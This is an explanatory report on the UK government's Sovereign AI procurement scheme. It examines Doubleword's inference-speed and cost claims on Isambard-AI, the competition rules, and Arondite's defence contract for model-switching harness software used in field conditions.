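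### What the gain is worth in money

A simple formula converts speed into cost:

**cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)**

Suppose a node costs £8 an hour, or £2 per chip. This is an illustrative figure, not Isambard-AI's actual cost.

| Setup | Output tokens per second | Gain over baseline | Cost per million output tokens at £8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
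| Baseline | 5,856 | – | £0.38 |
| Separate attention caches | 12,802 | 2.2 times | £0.17 |
| Separate caches and 8-bit arithmetic | 17,634 | 3.0 times | £0.13 |

A different hourly cost would change all three results in proportion, but tripling the output would still cut the cost per token by two-thirds, more than the 50% that Doubleword has promised the government. The formula assigns the whole cost to output tokens, although the node also processed about as many input tokens in the same time.

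### How much of the gain would carry over

Much of the improvement came from changing a documented setting. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a guide to running DeepSeek's earlier models, already lists both ways of dividing the work between four GPUs. The vLLM guide to V4 Flash now recommends the layout with separate caches. If Finn had started from that layout, the gain would have been 1.4-fold instead of threefold.

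A threefold gain over near-default settings is useful but not extraordinary, because default settings often leave that much room for improvement. Finn quoted a recent paper on AI agents that try to speed up inference. In that paper, serving software such as vLLM with default settings ran up to 4.05 times as fast as a basic program, while a simple automated search for better settings reached up to 11.53 times.

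The baseline was still realistic. The Isambard user guide explains how to run a model with vLLM on a single four-chip node, and someone who did so without specialist knowledge might well end up with something like Finn's first attempt. The government may be paying Doubleword partly for that knowledge.

Finn set out to maximise throughput "at all costs", which meant slow responses. With separate caches, the node had 2,752 requests in progress and finished about 12.5 each second, so an average request took about 220 seconds. A user would have received fewer than five tokens, or about 3.5 words, per second. The baseline was even slower, taking nearly six minutes per request.

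Waits like these do not matter if a department wants a million old documents summarised overnight. To keep a chatbot fast, the operator would have to run far fewer requests at once. Finn estimates that the switch to 8-bit arithmetic brings little benefit in batches below about 1,300, so a fast chat service would probably lose that part of the gain. Finn gave no results for smaller batches.

Real requests also vary in length. An official who asks for a summary sends a long document and gets a short answer, so the node would spend more of its time on prefill than it did in the benchmark.

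The result also covers only one node. In June, Finn's *UCCL-EP* explained why spreading a mixture-of-experts model over several of Isambard-AI's nodes was difficult. Each token may need experts on different nodes, so the GPUs have to exchange many small messages. DeepSeek's own software for this lets a GPU send commands directly to the network hardware, which Isambard-AI's Slingshot network does not allow.

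Finn's solution was to adapt UCCL-EP, free software in which the GPU writes its instructions to ordinary memory and the CPU passes them to the network. The data still travels directly between GPUs. The adaptation was still under way in June. By July Doubleword had built part of the software it needed to connect nodes, but Finn left the results for a later post. A service can still grow without this software by running a separate copy of the model on each node, if the model fits on one.

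### FlashOffload and the cost of long prompts

In June, *FlashOffload*, by Jamie Dborin, another of Doubleword's founders, described a way to process long prompts on a single GH200. Dborin used the same 160 GB model, which was too large for either the GPU's 96 GB of memory or the CPU's 120 GB and had to be split between them.

Keeping some of a model in the CPU's memory is called offloading, and it is usually slow. SGLang, another free program for running models, can do this, but the GPU stops whenever it reaches a layer with missing parameters until they arrive. FlashOffload copies the next layer's parameters while the GPU is working on the current layer. It reserves two areas of GPU memory, so that the GPU can use the parameters in one while the next set arrives in the other. The two areas then swap roles.

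The GPU avoids waiting only if the copying finishes before the calculation does:

**amount to copy ÷ speed of the link ≤ time the GPU needs for the current layer**

The link between the CPU and GPU on a GH200 can carry up to 450 GB per second. If a layer had 4.5 GB of parameters in the CPU's memory, copying them would take at least 10 milliseconds, and the GPU would need at least that much work to hide the delay. A long prompt provides enough work because the GPU processes thousands of tokens at once. Decoding generally doesn't, and the GPU stalled when Dborin tried this with 14 answers in progress.

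For a prompt of 16,384 tokens, FlashOffload cut the processing time from 2.1 seconds to 1.47, raising the speed by 42%, from about 7,800 tokens per second to 11,100. Dborin suggested using the method on temporary machines that only process prompts, while permanent machines generate the answers.

The post is titled "7x Cheaper Prefills", but most of that saving comes from a low rental price. Dborin assumed that a GH200 costs $1 an hour, a spot-market price for spare machines that their owners may take back at short notice. At 11,100 tokens per second, that is $0.025 per million input tokens. SGLang's ordinary offloading would have cost about $0.036 on the same machine.

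Dborin compared the $0.025 with DeepSeek's own price for the same model. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4 Flash on DeepSeek Platform* listed that price as $0.14 per million input tokens on 1 June, and CloudZero gave the same figure in July. DeepSeek's price was therefore 5.6 times Dborin's cost, not 7 times. If the chip cost $2 an hour, the ratio would fall to 2.8.

DeepSeek later raised its prices. In September, its *Models & Pricing* listed $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak times, which would make FlashOffload look about 9 or 18 times cheaper with no change to the software. Each comparison sets only the rent of a fully used machine against a retail price, which also has to cover staff, idle hours and any profit.

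### The "70x faster" starts

That month, Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* made bigger claims for Doubleword's work, crediting the company with "70x faster model cold starts" and a fourfold compression of the attention cache "on Isambard". Hazell, who works at the centre that runs the machine, also presented the faster starts as a result from Isambard-AI.

A cold start means getting a model ready to answer its first request on a machine that is not yet running it. The figure of 70 matches Finn's *Cloudburst*, but Finn ran that test on a server in Sydney with Nvidia's newer B200 chips and a different model, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. It started 72 times faster, in 9.6 seconds instead of 695.

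Finn saved a copy of the running program after it had finished its preparations, then restored that copy later instead of starting from scratch. This reduced the time to 32.1 seconds, and removing unnecessary work cut it to 24.5. Reaching 9.6 seconds required a helper program to load the model's parameters into the server's main memory beforehand.

The starting point of 695 seconds was unusually slow because Finn had deliberately cleared the data that the server would normally keep in memory. The server therefore spent 531 seconds loading parameters from disk. Finn acknowledged that this would rarely happen except after a reboot. An ordinary restart took 88 seconds, and the new method was nine times faster than that.

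A large speedup can still leave a long wait. Nvidia's similar method made starts only 21 times faster, but it started a model of about the same size in under five seconds. In August, Stoyanov's *On-the-fly snapshot compression for elastic inference at scale* reported further results from Doubleword, this time on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model took 184 seconds to restore and produce its first token, even after Stoyanov had compressed the saved copy.

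Neither of Doubleword's posts on fast starts includes a result for Isambard-AI. The company may have repeated the test there without publishing the results, but Nvidia and Hazell gave no details that would confirm this. Faster starts would still help a government service, because the operator could switch off idle machines and restart them quickly when demand rose.

The claim about the cache has a similar history. Finn's *Speculative KV coding*, described in the text as "an early research note", reports tests on Qwen models and does not mention Isambard-AI. The method uses a version of a model that is cheaper to run to predict what the full model's cache will contain, then stores only the corrections. It made caches between 3.1 and 3.9 times smaller without losing any information. But running the extra model costs money, and Finn had not yet established whether the method would save more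 than it cost.

### The "90–95% lower cost"

Nvidia presented the faster starts and smaller caches as the reason Doubleword's inference costs 90–95% less than that of "other leading inference providers". That explanation is hard to accept because one of the two methods was still early research. Nvidia did not show a calculation or name the providers, and Hazell repeated the figure without adding a source.

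List prices offer a partial check. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives the company's prices for the model it tested on Isambard-AI. DeepSeek also sells the model directly.

| Provider and service | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Doubleword, immediate answers | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| Doubleword, answers within 24 hours | $0.05 | $0.09 |
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
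| DeepSeek, September 2026, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek, September 2026, peak | $0.44 | $1.32 |

Compared with DeepSeek's June prices, Doubleword is 36% cheaper for immediate answers and 64% to 68% cheaper for customers who can wait a day. These savings are substantial but well short of 90%. Immediate answers are also in limited supply, because Doubleword's service is, in its own words, "primarily a batch API", meaning one for work that can wait.

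Doubleword's savings are about the size that Nvidia claimed only when compared with DeepSeek's peak prices in September. Doubleword's 24-hour service is 89% cheaper than those prices for input and 93% cheaper for output. But DeepSeek was still charging its old price in July, so Nvidia's June claim cannot have been based on the September prices. The peak rate also applies for only seven hours each weekday, all between 1am and 10am in British winter time, so most of a British office's working day is off-peak.

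Nvidia may have been comparing open-weight models on Doubleword's service with much more expensive closed models from other companies. A 90% price gap would then be plausible, but most of it would come from choosing a cheaper model, and a customer could get much of the same saving from any company that hosts such a model.

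## The procurement competitions and their rules, April to December 2026

Doubleword received its time on Isambard-AI in April 2026, while the government was still working out how to buy research from companies like it. That month the government published a request for information, which asks possible suppliers for their views before a competition. Stotles' *Request for Information*, a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking website, gives the original plan as £80 million for contracts of up to £5 million each, lasting 12 to 24 months. Companies had until 16 May to reply.

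John Healey, the Chancellor, announced the finished scheme on 31 August at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. It now had up to £100 million. The minimum contract value was £250,000 and the maximum was £10 million, up from £5 million in April. The government expected most contracts to be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026).

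The government also took more control over what companies could propose. In April it had considered letting them bring their own projects that matched one of Sovereign AI's five priority areas, alongside problems set by departments. At the launch it invited bids only on four problems it had chosen. Companies with ideas for transport or energy, which the April notice had mentioned, would have to wait for a later challenge.

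### From £100 million to £180 million

In September, Sovereign AI still listed the ceiling as £100 million on a web page advertising a supplier briefing on the 7th, which was fully booked. It later changed the figure on that page to £180 million without giving a reason. EconoTimes attributed the increase to the Budget, which Healey delivered in late October.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published a few days earlier, described part of the Budget's AI package. It put the extra money for Sovereign AI's investment fund at £60 million, but the government's later total for the fund implied £140 million. The £80 million difference is exactly the amount added to the procurement scheme, so the larger figure may well cover both.

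The Treasury argued that the package would make the UK less dependent on other countries, but that does not explain why ministers chose to expand this scheme. They cannot have been responding to its results, because the government raised the budget by 80% before naming a winner, despite having described the first competitions as a test of how to run the scheme. The first deadline, 1 October, had passed before the increase, so the number or quality of the bids may have encouraged ministers.

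At the average size of the first two awards, £2.55 million, the government would need to sign about 69 more contracts to spend the rest of the money.

### The four challenges

The health challenge is the broadest. Companies can offer almost any system that automates work, coordinates care or helps staff make decisions, as long as it produces measurable savings across the National Health Service. Those savings will be hard to prove with a demonstrator. If software saves a hospital doctor an hour a day, the health service becomes more productive only if the hospital uses that hour well, and hospitals with different computer systems and ways of working may not get the same benefit.

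For defence, the government wants AI that works on vehicles, ships and aircraft, in the field, and for soldiers fighting on foot. Sovereign AI described "critical gaps" in what the military calls edge AI, which runs on equipment near its users instead of in a distant data centre. Such equipment has less computing power and may lose its network connection. The AI must also be modular, so that the armed forces can change one part without replacing the rest. Arondite's project fits that requirement closely because it lets them swap models.

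In the computing challenge, companies can propose new hardware or software to get more from the public supercomputers in the AI Research Resource, including ways to combine different kinds of chip in one system. If the same machines can do more work, the government can offer researchers and businesses more computing time without buying as many chips. Doubleword had an advantage because it had already published results from one of these supercomputers.

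The challenge on AI agents is the most specific. A chief information security officer, who is in charge of an organisation's cybersecurity, needs to decide whether an agent is safe enough for a particular job. An agent that only reads a staff calendar can do less damage than one that can also pay invoices. Companies can develop a method for judging such risks, preferably automatic, or reduce them through an agent's design, monitoring and controls.

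For the agent challenge, the government prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. This may limit what a company can charge. If rivals can freely copy most of the product, the company has to earn money from support, hosting or additional features. Cybersecurity companies may have another source of public money, because in October HM Treasury announced a separate £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity innovators.

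The health and agent challenges have no winners so far, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the bids, since some contracts may take longer to agree.

### Who can bid

Bidders must be start-ups or small and medium-sized businesses that are registered in the UK and develop AI there. A company registered in the UK can still be foreign-owned. Medium-sized usually means fewer than 250 employees, so Arondite would still qualify by headcount with the 150 it expects to have by summer 2027.

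Salvador reported that bidders need no minimum turnover, trading history, net assets or cash reserves. Public buyers often set such minimums to avoid suppliers that might collapse during a contract. For example, a buyer that required annual turnover of twice the contract's value would exclude any company with sales below £4 million from a £2 million contract. Many AI start-ups have little revenue while developing their first product, even if they have raised plenty of money.

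Start-ups can also run short of cash when a customer pays only after the work is done, so the government may pay some of the money upfront if a company shows that it needs this to take part. These concessions mean the government takes on more of the risk. If a company fails after receiving an upfront payment, the government may lose the money without getting the technology.

The technology has to be past basic research but not yet ready for general use. Under the competition guidance, the scheme accepts projects at technology readiness levels 4 to 8, on a nine-point scale that runs from a basic scientific idea to a system proven in normal use. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and by level 8 a complete system has passed its tests.

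The competition covers a wide range of technology readiness levels. A company at level 4 may need most of its contract to get the technology working, while a company at level 8 mainly needs a customer willing to try it. The Ministry of Defence advertised a "high tolerance" for technology at low readiness levels, so it may accept more technical risk than the other departments.

### How the government chooses

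A company must join an approved supplier list before it can submit a full proposal. The Sovereign AI team, independent technical experts and the department with the problem judge the proposals against criteria in the competition guidance. The first round was quick for public procurement. Companies had 31 days to apply after the launch, and the government named two winners 62 days after the deadline.

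Sovereign AI allocated computing time by separate criteria, which give some idea of what it values. It considered a company's strategic importance to the UK, its growth prospects, the quality of its research and its need for computing power. A department buying a product also has to know whether it will solve the department's problem, which is a good reason to include the department in the decision.

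Sovereign AI's investments could create a conflict of interest. It owns shares in Callosum, which makes software for combining different kinds of chip, one of the areas the computing challenge covers. If Callosum bid, Sovereign AI would be judging a company whose success would increase the value of those shares. The departments and outside experts provide some protection, but how much depends on whether they can overrule the Sovereign AI team.

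The government introduced the scheme partly for companies that lacked the size or track record to win public contracts. Its first two winners already had links with the state. Arondite was supplying the armed forces, and Doubleword had used a public supercomputer. These links may have helped assessors see that the companies could do the work, but neither award shows that the scheme can find good companies the government does not already know.

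### The law on buying research

The Procurement Act 2023 sets the rules for most public buying in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It exempts many contracts for research and development services meant to benefit the public. The exemption is useful because a department that wants something new often cannot write the detailed specification an ordinary competition needs.

The scheme's rules fit this exemption well, so it is probably the legal basis for the contracts. Each project must spend at least half its contract's value directly on research and development services, which would be £1 million for Doubleword and £1.55 million for Arondite. Sovereign AI limits the scheme to "pre-commercial" work, meaning the development and testing that come before a company supplies a product in quantity. An exemption would also make it easier to restrict the competition to UK-registered companies, because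 ordinary procurement law gives suppliers from many of Britain's trading partners a right to equal treatment.

Another government AI programme has used the exemption openly. *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), published on Find Tender, the official website for public contracts, labels the purchase of prototype tutoring tools as exempt because it is research and development. As in the Sovereign AI scheme, suppliers own the intellectual property they create.

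Buyers generally do not have to publish the usual notices for exempt contracts, but the tutoring programme published an award notice and details of its contract in July 2026. Similar notices for Arondite and Doubleword would help outsiders check what the government has bought and when each company must deliver it. Most of what the public knows about the two contracts comes from announcements by ministers and the companies, who all want the awards to look good.

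The contracts cover only pre-commercial work, and Salvador noted that winning one does not guarantee that the government will deploy the technology. Even if a demonstrator works well, a department that wants the finished product will ordinarily have to buy it separately, perhaps through a competition that the developer could lose.

### Ownership and the right to use the results

Research contracts usually distinguish background intellectual property, which the company brings to the project, such as software it has already written, from foreground intellectual property, which it creates during the project. In the April notice, the government proposed that companies should own both and be free to sell the results to anyone.

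The government said it would keep "usage rights" to the foreground property to comply with procurement law and to retain the knowledge gained. The legal reason is probably that a payment starts to look like a subsidy if the buyer receives nothing for it. The government did not intend to take a share of any profits.

The final terms are similar. According to Salvador, the government receives a licence to use a project's outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes. A department should therefore not have to pay twice for the same development work.

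The licence's usefulness will depend on how much of the product it covers. Arondite's existing Cobalt platform is background property, while the AI capabilities the company develops under the contract are foreground property. If the new capabilities work only inside Cobalt, a right to use them is worth little to a department that does not also pay for Cobalt. The government might then be free to change AI models but still depend on Arondite for the platform.

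A licence would be more valuable if it let the government give the software to another company to run or improve. Without that right, the government could be locked in to the original supplier. "Public-sector purposes" could cover such an arrangement, but the phrase alone does not make that clear.

There are good arguments for leaving ownership with the companies. Few departments are equipped to turn a prototype into a product and sell it abroad, and investors would be less interested in a company that did not own its main technology. A company that expects to profit from other customers may also accept a lower price from the government. However, future profits could leave the country if a foreign buyer acquired the company, although the government would normally keep its right to use the results.

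### The round opening on 7 December

In August, Salvador reported that two more assessment rounds would follow the October deadline, closing on 1 December 2026 and 1 February 2027. It is unclear how the 7 December opening that Wraight reported fits this original timetable.

The government may have accepted a second set of bids until 1 December and may now be inviting bids for the February deadline. Companies would then have eight weeks, including Christmas, which is almost twice as long as in the first round. It may instead have changed the timetable or be launching new challenges, which it promised in August. Sovereign AI's web page still listed only the original four challenges after the budget had risen to £180 million.

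### Does an early customer help a young company?

The government hopes its contracts will give companies revenue and credibility and make private investors more willing to back them. This is hard to test, because a company good enough to win a contract might have done well without it. Economists can partly solve this problem by comparing applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar in most ways except that one received the money.

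Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, used this method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study US Department of Energy research grants to small companies. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The effect was stronger for companies that were short of money.

Howell's explanation only partly supports the British government's. The grants seemed to help because companies used them to build and test prototypes, and investors showed little sign of treating a grant as a mark of quality. If the same is true in Britain, the chance to test a product will help a winner more than the prestige of a government contract. Howell also found that larger grants of about $1 million, which some companies received later, did not measurably improve their chances of raising venture capital, and most of the British contracts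 will be at least that large.

A grant does not provide a customer, however. *Opening up Military Innovation*, a 2021 paper by Howell and three co-authors, is more relevant to the British scheme because it is about US Air Force research contracts. The Air Force had traditionally asked small companies for specific technologies. In 2018 it also began holding "open" competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The first contracts in these competitions were worth only about $50,000.

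Howell and co-authors again compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win other defence contracts. Winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on these outcomes, but made a company more likely to win further contracts from the same small-business research programme. Some companies had apparently come to specialise in winning research contracts instead of selling products.

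This suggests that an early government customer can help, but that the design of the competition matters. The British scheme falls between the two American types. Its health challenge leaves companies almost as free as an open competition would, while its agent challenge is closer to a traditional request. The government's April idea of letting companies propose their own projects would have been closer to the open competitions.

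The American results may not fully apply to Britain. The US armed forces have a much larger budget, so a successful test can lead to much bigger orders, and American start-ups have access to more venture capital. The Air Force study also covered many kinds of technology, while the British scheme pays only for AI, which investors were already keen to fund in 2026. A contract may make less difference to a company that could have raised the money anyway.

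Britain already buys research from small companies through the Small Business Research Initiative. Like the new scheme, the initiative pays companies to develop solutions to public-sector problems and lets them keep the intellectual property. David Connell, a Cambridge researcher who had long campaigned for such a programme, reviewed it for the government in 2017. He thought the initiative was valuable but departments used it unevenly, and he recommended expanding it with money from a central fund.

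Connell's review covers a setting closer to the Sovereign AI scheme than Howell's studies do, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it did not compare narrow winners with narrow losers. Its practical advice is still relevant because a department with no money set aside for experiments has little reason to risk its ordinary budget on an unproven start-up. Sovereign AI's central budget deals with that problem during development, but a department that likes the result may still have to buy the finished product with its own money.

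## Arondite's £3.1 million defence contract

Arondite already had a public-sector customer when it won the Sovereign AI contract. Will Blyth, a former British Army officer, and Rob Underhill, an engineer, founded the London company in December 2023. On 12 November 2026, three weeks before the Sovereign AI award, the government announced that the Royal Navy would put Arondite's Cobalt software into service across the UK Commando Force, the amphibious force built around the Royal Marines. The government described the deal only as "multi-million pound". Nexithon Technologies' *Britain Bought the Glue* (2026) reports that Arondite told the trade publication Tectonic Defense the deal was worth about £6 million, which would make it almost twice the size of the Sovereign AI contract.

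The company tripled its staff to 80 in 2026. It plans to open its first foreign office, in Oslo, and to invest £35 million in Norway over five years. The two contracts bring in about £9 million, so Arondite needs investors or many more customers to pay for that expansion. Its backers include the venture-capital firm Index Ventures, according to Resilience Media. Tech.eu's *Former Palantir exec’s UK defence startup Arondite raises $30M* (2026) reported in December that the company had raised $30 million, or about £23 million. The Sovereign AI award probably came too late to explain much of that round, because investors normally take months to agree a round of that size.

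### What Cobalt does

Armed forces buy drones, cameras, radars and crewless boats from many manufacturers, and each tends to come with its own control software. An operator may have to watch several screens and copy information from one to another. Cobalt puts the data on one display and lets the operator coordinate the machines from there. In Forces News' *UK Commandos get AI-powered mission software as British start-up scales*, Blyth said Cobalt brings together "all the disparate kit that defence is buying", including systems that were never designed to work together.

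Commandos tried this earlier in 2026 at Exercise Spring Sabre in Plymouth, where a crewless boat approached a defended beach and released a drone, a task that would otherwise have endangered people. Forces News gave no measurements of Cobalt's performance. Arondite has also partnered with Babcock, a large British defence and engineering company, to develop autonomous systems for navies. Biggs (2025), in *Arondite and Babcock partner to move the British Royal Navy closer*, reported that Cobalt would be at the centre of that work.

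The Cabinet Office said the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade (the British Army's airborne force) "already use" Cobalt. Yet the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026), published three weeks earlier, described the rollout to commando units as still to come. Some commandos had clearly used the software by then, but most of the force may still be waiting for it.

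The Navy contract should also help the commandos work with allies in the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European countries. Norwegian units will test Cobalt during joint deployments. *Arondite to equip UK Commando Force with Cobalt AI software* (Chapman, 2026) described the platform as a foundation for adding more hardware and AI later. Sovereign Harness is one such addition.

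### Taskforce RAID

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or RAID, in June 2026. It reports to Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, and it has £100 million to spend. The government's web page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists its four areas of work:

- analysing intelligence to support decisions
- understanding the electromagnetic environment, which includes radio signals and jamming
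- military planning
- autonomous vehicles, boats and aircraft.

RAID is exempt from some of the usual financial and procedural controls, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, in which Knighton promised that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing". But defence founders and investors told Coulter, a journalist at the start-up news site Sifted, that the ministry's slow procurement could undermine it.

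The RAID taskforce judges itself by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", but the procurement scheme pays for demonstrators, so Arondite could fulfil its contract and still fall short of what RAID wants. If the demonstrator works, RAID could in principle pay for wider use, since its budget is about 32 times the value of the contract.

Knighton has also given a military reason for making models easy to change. In a June speech reported in City AM's *UK defence chief*, he said the armed forces would have a clear advantage if they could use new models as developers update them, "every six months or quicker". A ministry that needed a year to replace a model would always be using an old one, even if no foreign government cut off its access.

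### What Sovereign Harness adds

In AI engineering, a harness is the software that supplies a model with instructions and data, carries out the actions the model requests and checks the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) calls it the "runtime layer" of AI agents, meaning the software that runs while the model is working.

Model switching could be one of the two AI capabilities the Cabinet Office announced, or the technology underlying both.

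BriefTea's *British AI firms win first defence contracts under £180m scheme*, a news brief of about sixty words, describes the project more specifically, as an AI planning tool that generates military options for frontline operations. It credits the government's press release, but the release's account of the contract mentions model switching and use on the front line, not planning or options. The brief's headline also loosely calls both awards defence contracts.

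The description is plausible, because planning is one of RAID's four areas and Cobalt already holds much of the information a planner needs. But neither Arondite nor the ministry has confirmed it.

If it is right, the tool would help military planners, who normally draft several possible courses of action, compare their risks and present them to a commander, who chooses one. A language model could produce the first drafts in minutes. It could also leave out the best option, and a commander who saw only three alternatives might not notice.

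### How software can switch between models

Little is public about how Sovereign Harness works internally, beyond the promise of switching. Engineers generally build this kind of software from the parts described below, though Arondite's version may differ.

The first part is a common interface, a fixed format for requests and answers. A mapping program that needs a summary of drone reports uses this format to send the task, the reports and the required form of the answer, so it needs no code specific to any supplier's model.

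An adapter then translates the request for the chosen model. Suppliers differ in how they arrange instructions, how much text they accept and how their models request actions. The adapter handles these differences and converts the reply back into the common format. Engineers can add a model by writing one new adapter, without changing the mapping program.

A common interface saves more work as the number of programs grows. Suppose the armed forces have ten programs and want to use five models with each. Connecting every program directly to every model takes 10 × 5 = 50 connections. With a common interface, each program and each model connects once, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15 connections. Replacing a model then means changing one connection instead of ten.

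Models also need data and tools. A language model cannot look up a boat's position by itself, so it produces a request in a set format. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The same method can let a model send a message or change a drone's route, so the harness should check what the user may see and do before it carries out any request. If those rules are in the harness rather than the model's instructions, replacing the model does not expand access.

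Finally, the harness logs the model's version, the data the model received, the actions it requested and its answer. Engineers can use these records to find the cause of a mistake, or to send old requests to a new model and compare the results.

Even with the adapter, two models can behave differently. Developers often spend weeks adjusting instructions until one model performs a task well, and the same instructions may work badly with another. The adapter can guarantee the form of an answer but not its quality, so the ministry would still need to retest a system after changing its model.

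### Why the front line is difficult

The Cabinet Office promised AI that works "even in the toughest frontline conditions", and Sovereign AI used its defence challenge to ask for AI that works in "disconnected and distributed environments". Most people use the best models over a fast connection to a data centre, which a unit in the field may not have. Mountains block radio signals, enemies jam them, and a unit may stay off the radio to avoid revealing its position.

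The alternative is to run a model on a computer that the unit carries, and its memory then limits the size of the model. The memory needed for the parameters is:

**number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes**

A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 120 billion bits. At 8 bits per byte, that is 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes (GB). The table gives the same calculation for a smaller model and for one the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model Doubleword tested on Isambard-AI.

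| Model size | 16 bits per parameter | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 284 billion parameters | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |

These figures are minimums, because the attention cache, the operating system and Cobalt also need memory. A computer with 16 GB would struggle to run the 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but one with 32 GB should be able to run it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up about 160 GB instead of 142 GB because some of its parameters are stored at more than 4 bits.

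Memory also limits speed. To produce each token for a single user, the computer has to fetch every parameter the model uses. If it can fetch 150 GB per second, a 15 GB model can produce at most ten tokens per second, or about seven or eight words. A mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token fetches 1.5 GB, which raises the limit to 100 tokens per second. These models suit small computers if all the experts fit in memory.

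Power is scarce too. A 200 watt-hour battery would run a 50-watt computer for four hours, and soldiers on foot have to carry every spare. Vehicles and ships can supply far more electricity, so a frigate might run a much larger model than a foot patrol can.

A unit also has to load its models before it leaves. Over a one-megabit-per-second radio link, a 15 GB model would take more than 33 hours to download. In the field, the unit can therefore switch only between models already on the machine, or to a distant one when the link works.

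The UK government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and keeps the more sensitive material on separate networks. A user cannot send Secret reports to a commercial model on the public internet, even with a good connection. Each network needs its own approved models and computers, which raises the cost and leaves some machines idle while others are busy. Logs also need protecting because they contain copies of the reports.

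The Ministry of Defence's June memo to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), set an aim of providing the most advanced models "as soon as possible across all classifications". For a closed model, that depends on whether the developer will install a copy on a secret network or work with a cloud company that runs such a network.

### When the link fails

An invented example shows how a switch might work. A commando headquarters on the Norwegian coast normally uses a large model in a British data centre and keeps a 30-billion-parameter model on its own computer as a reserve. At 2am an officer asks for three ways to resupply a patrol before dawn. The harness gathers the relevant reports, checks that the officer is allowed to see them, and sends the request by satellite.

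Then jamming cuts the link. After ten seconds without a reply, the harness tries once more, marks the remote model as unavailable and looks for a local model approved for this task and secrecy level. It finds the reserve model, and the adapter rewrites the request to suit it.

The reports come to 60,000 tokens, but the headquarters has limited the local model to 16,000 to save memory. The harness has to leave out most of the material, so it selects the newest reports and those that mention the patrol's area. The local model produces three options, which appear on the officer's screen in the usual format.

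One of the omitted reports, from two days earlier, said a bridge on the second route could not carry vehicles. The large model would have received that report and might have ruled the route out. The local model recommends the route in equally confident language. A good harness would show the officer which model produced the answer, how old the data was and how many reports were left out.

| Part of the service | After the switch |
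|---|---|
| Screen and form of the answer | The same |
| What the officer may see and do | The same |
| Reports stored at the headquarters | Still available, though the model may receive fewer of them |
| Weather and reports from elsewhere | No newer than the last update before the link failed |
| Quality of the reasoning | Probably lower |
| Speed | Slower or faster, depending on the computer and the link |
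| Requests the model refuses | Possibly different, because developers train their models differently |

The system has to handle actions more carefully than answers. Suppose the large model had sent the harness a request to reserve a boat just before the link failed. The local model might reserve a second boat unless the harness checks its log. Engineers usually give each action a unique number, so that the system carries it out only once even if it receives the request twice.

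### How much autonomy switching provides

The Cabinet Office expects the contract to increase "strategic autonomy". Being able to switch models easily would help when one supplier fails. For example, if a military program had relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 through a harness when the American order took effect in June, its operators could have moved to another approved model without rewriting the program.

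Switching would help much less if Washington restricted every leading American model at once. The same June memo, published two days before the order, promised to "work with the US Government" to help Britain get access to those models. To protect itself against a wider ban, the ministry would need a good enough model on computers it controls. Sovereign Harness could make that model easy to use, but cannot make it as good as the one it replaces.

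The armed forces would still depend on Arondite for the platform, and Cobalt will become harder to remove as it connects more equipment. Another company would have to rebuild the connections to drones and sensors, copy the permission rules and retrain staff. Arondite is only three years old, and it could fail, raise its prices or be sold to a foreign buyer. Concentrating access in one platform also gives hackers a more valuable target.

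Larger companies want this position too. Thales' *The harness, not the model* calls the harness "Defence's real AI decision" in its title. Thales, a French defence group with a large British business, sells AI to armed forces, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It expects British defence spending on AI and autonomy to rise from £380 million next year to £1.3 billion by the end of the decade, which is a good reason for companies to compete. Nexithon Technologies thought it unclear whether companies like Arondite or the big makers of military equipment would profit most from the software that connects everything. It noted that Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, had published some of the interfaces to its own battlefield software.

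Supporters of modular design reasonably answer the worry about Arondite by pointing to open interfaces, whose specifications anyone may read and use. These would let another company write an adapter or replace one part of the system without starting again. The ministry could also control the permission rules and logs itself and buy only the other parts. Its June memo said it would look to create a "modular, open-architecture procurement model" that avoids lock-in. In a white paper, Thales (2026) similarly argued for many connected AI systems instead of a single central programme. Thales has a commercial interest in a market with room for several suppliers, but the ministry would also benefit from one.

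However, a platform can be only partly open. A company can publish the interface for connecting models but keep its format for storing mission plans private, and a customer with years of plans in that format would still find it hard to leave. The ministry could check for this during the project by asking a rival to connect a new model to Cobalt and to move a working mission from Cobalt to a different platform, both without Arondite's help. The government's promise about swapping models covers only the first task, but the second would show whether the armed forces could also replace Arondite.

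## How the Ministry of Defence tests and governs the AI it buys

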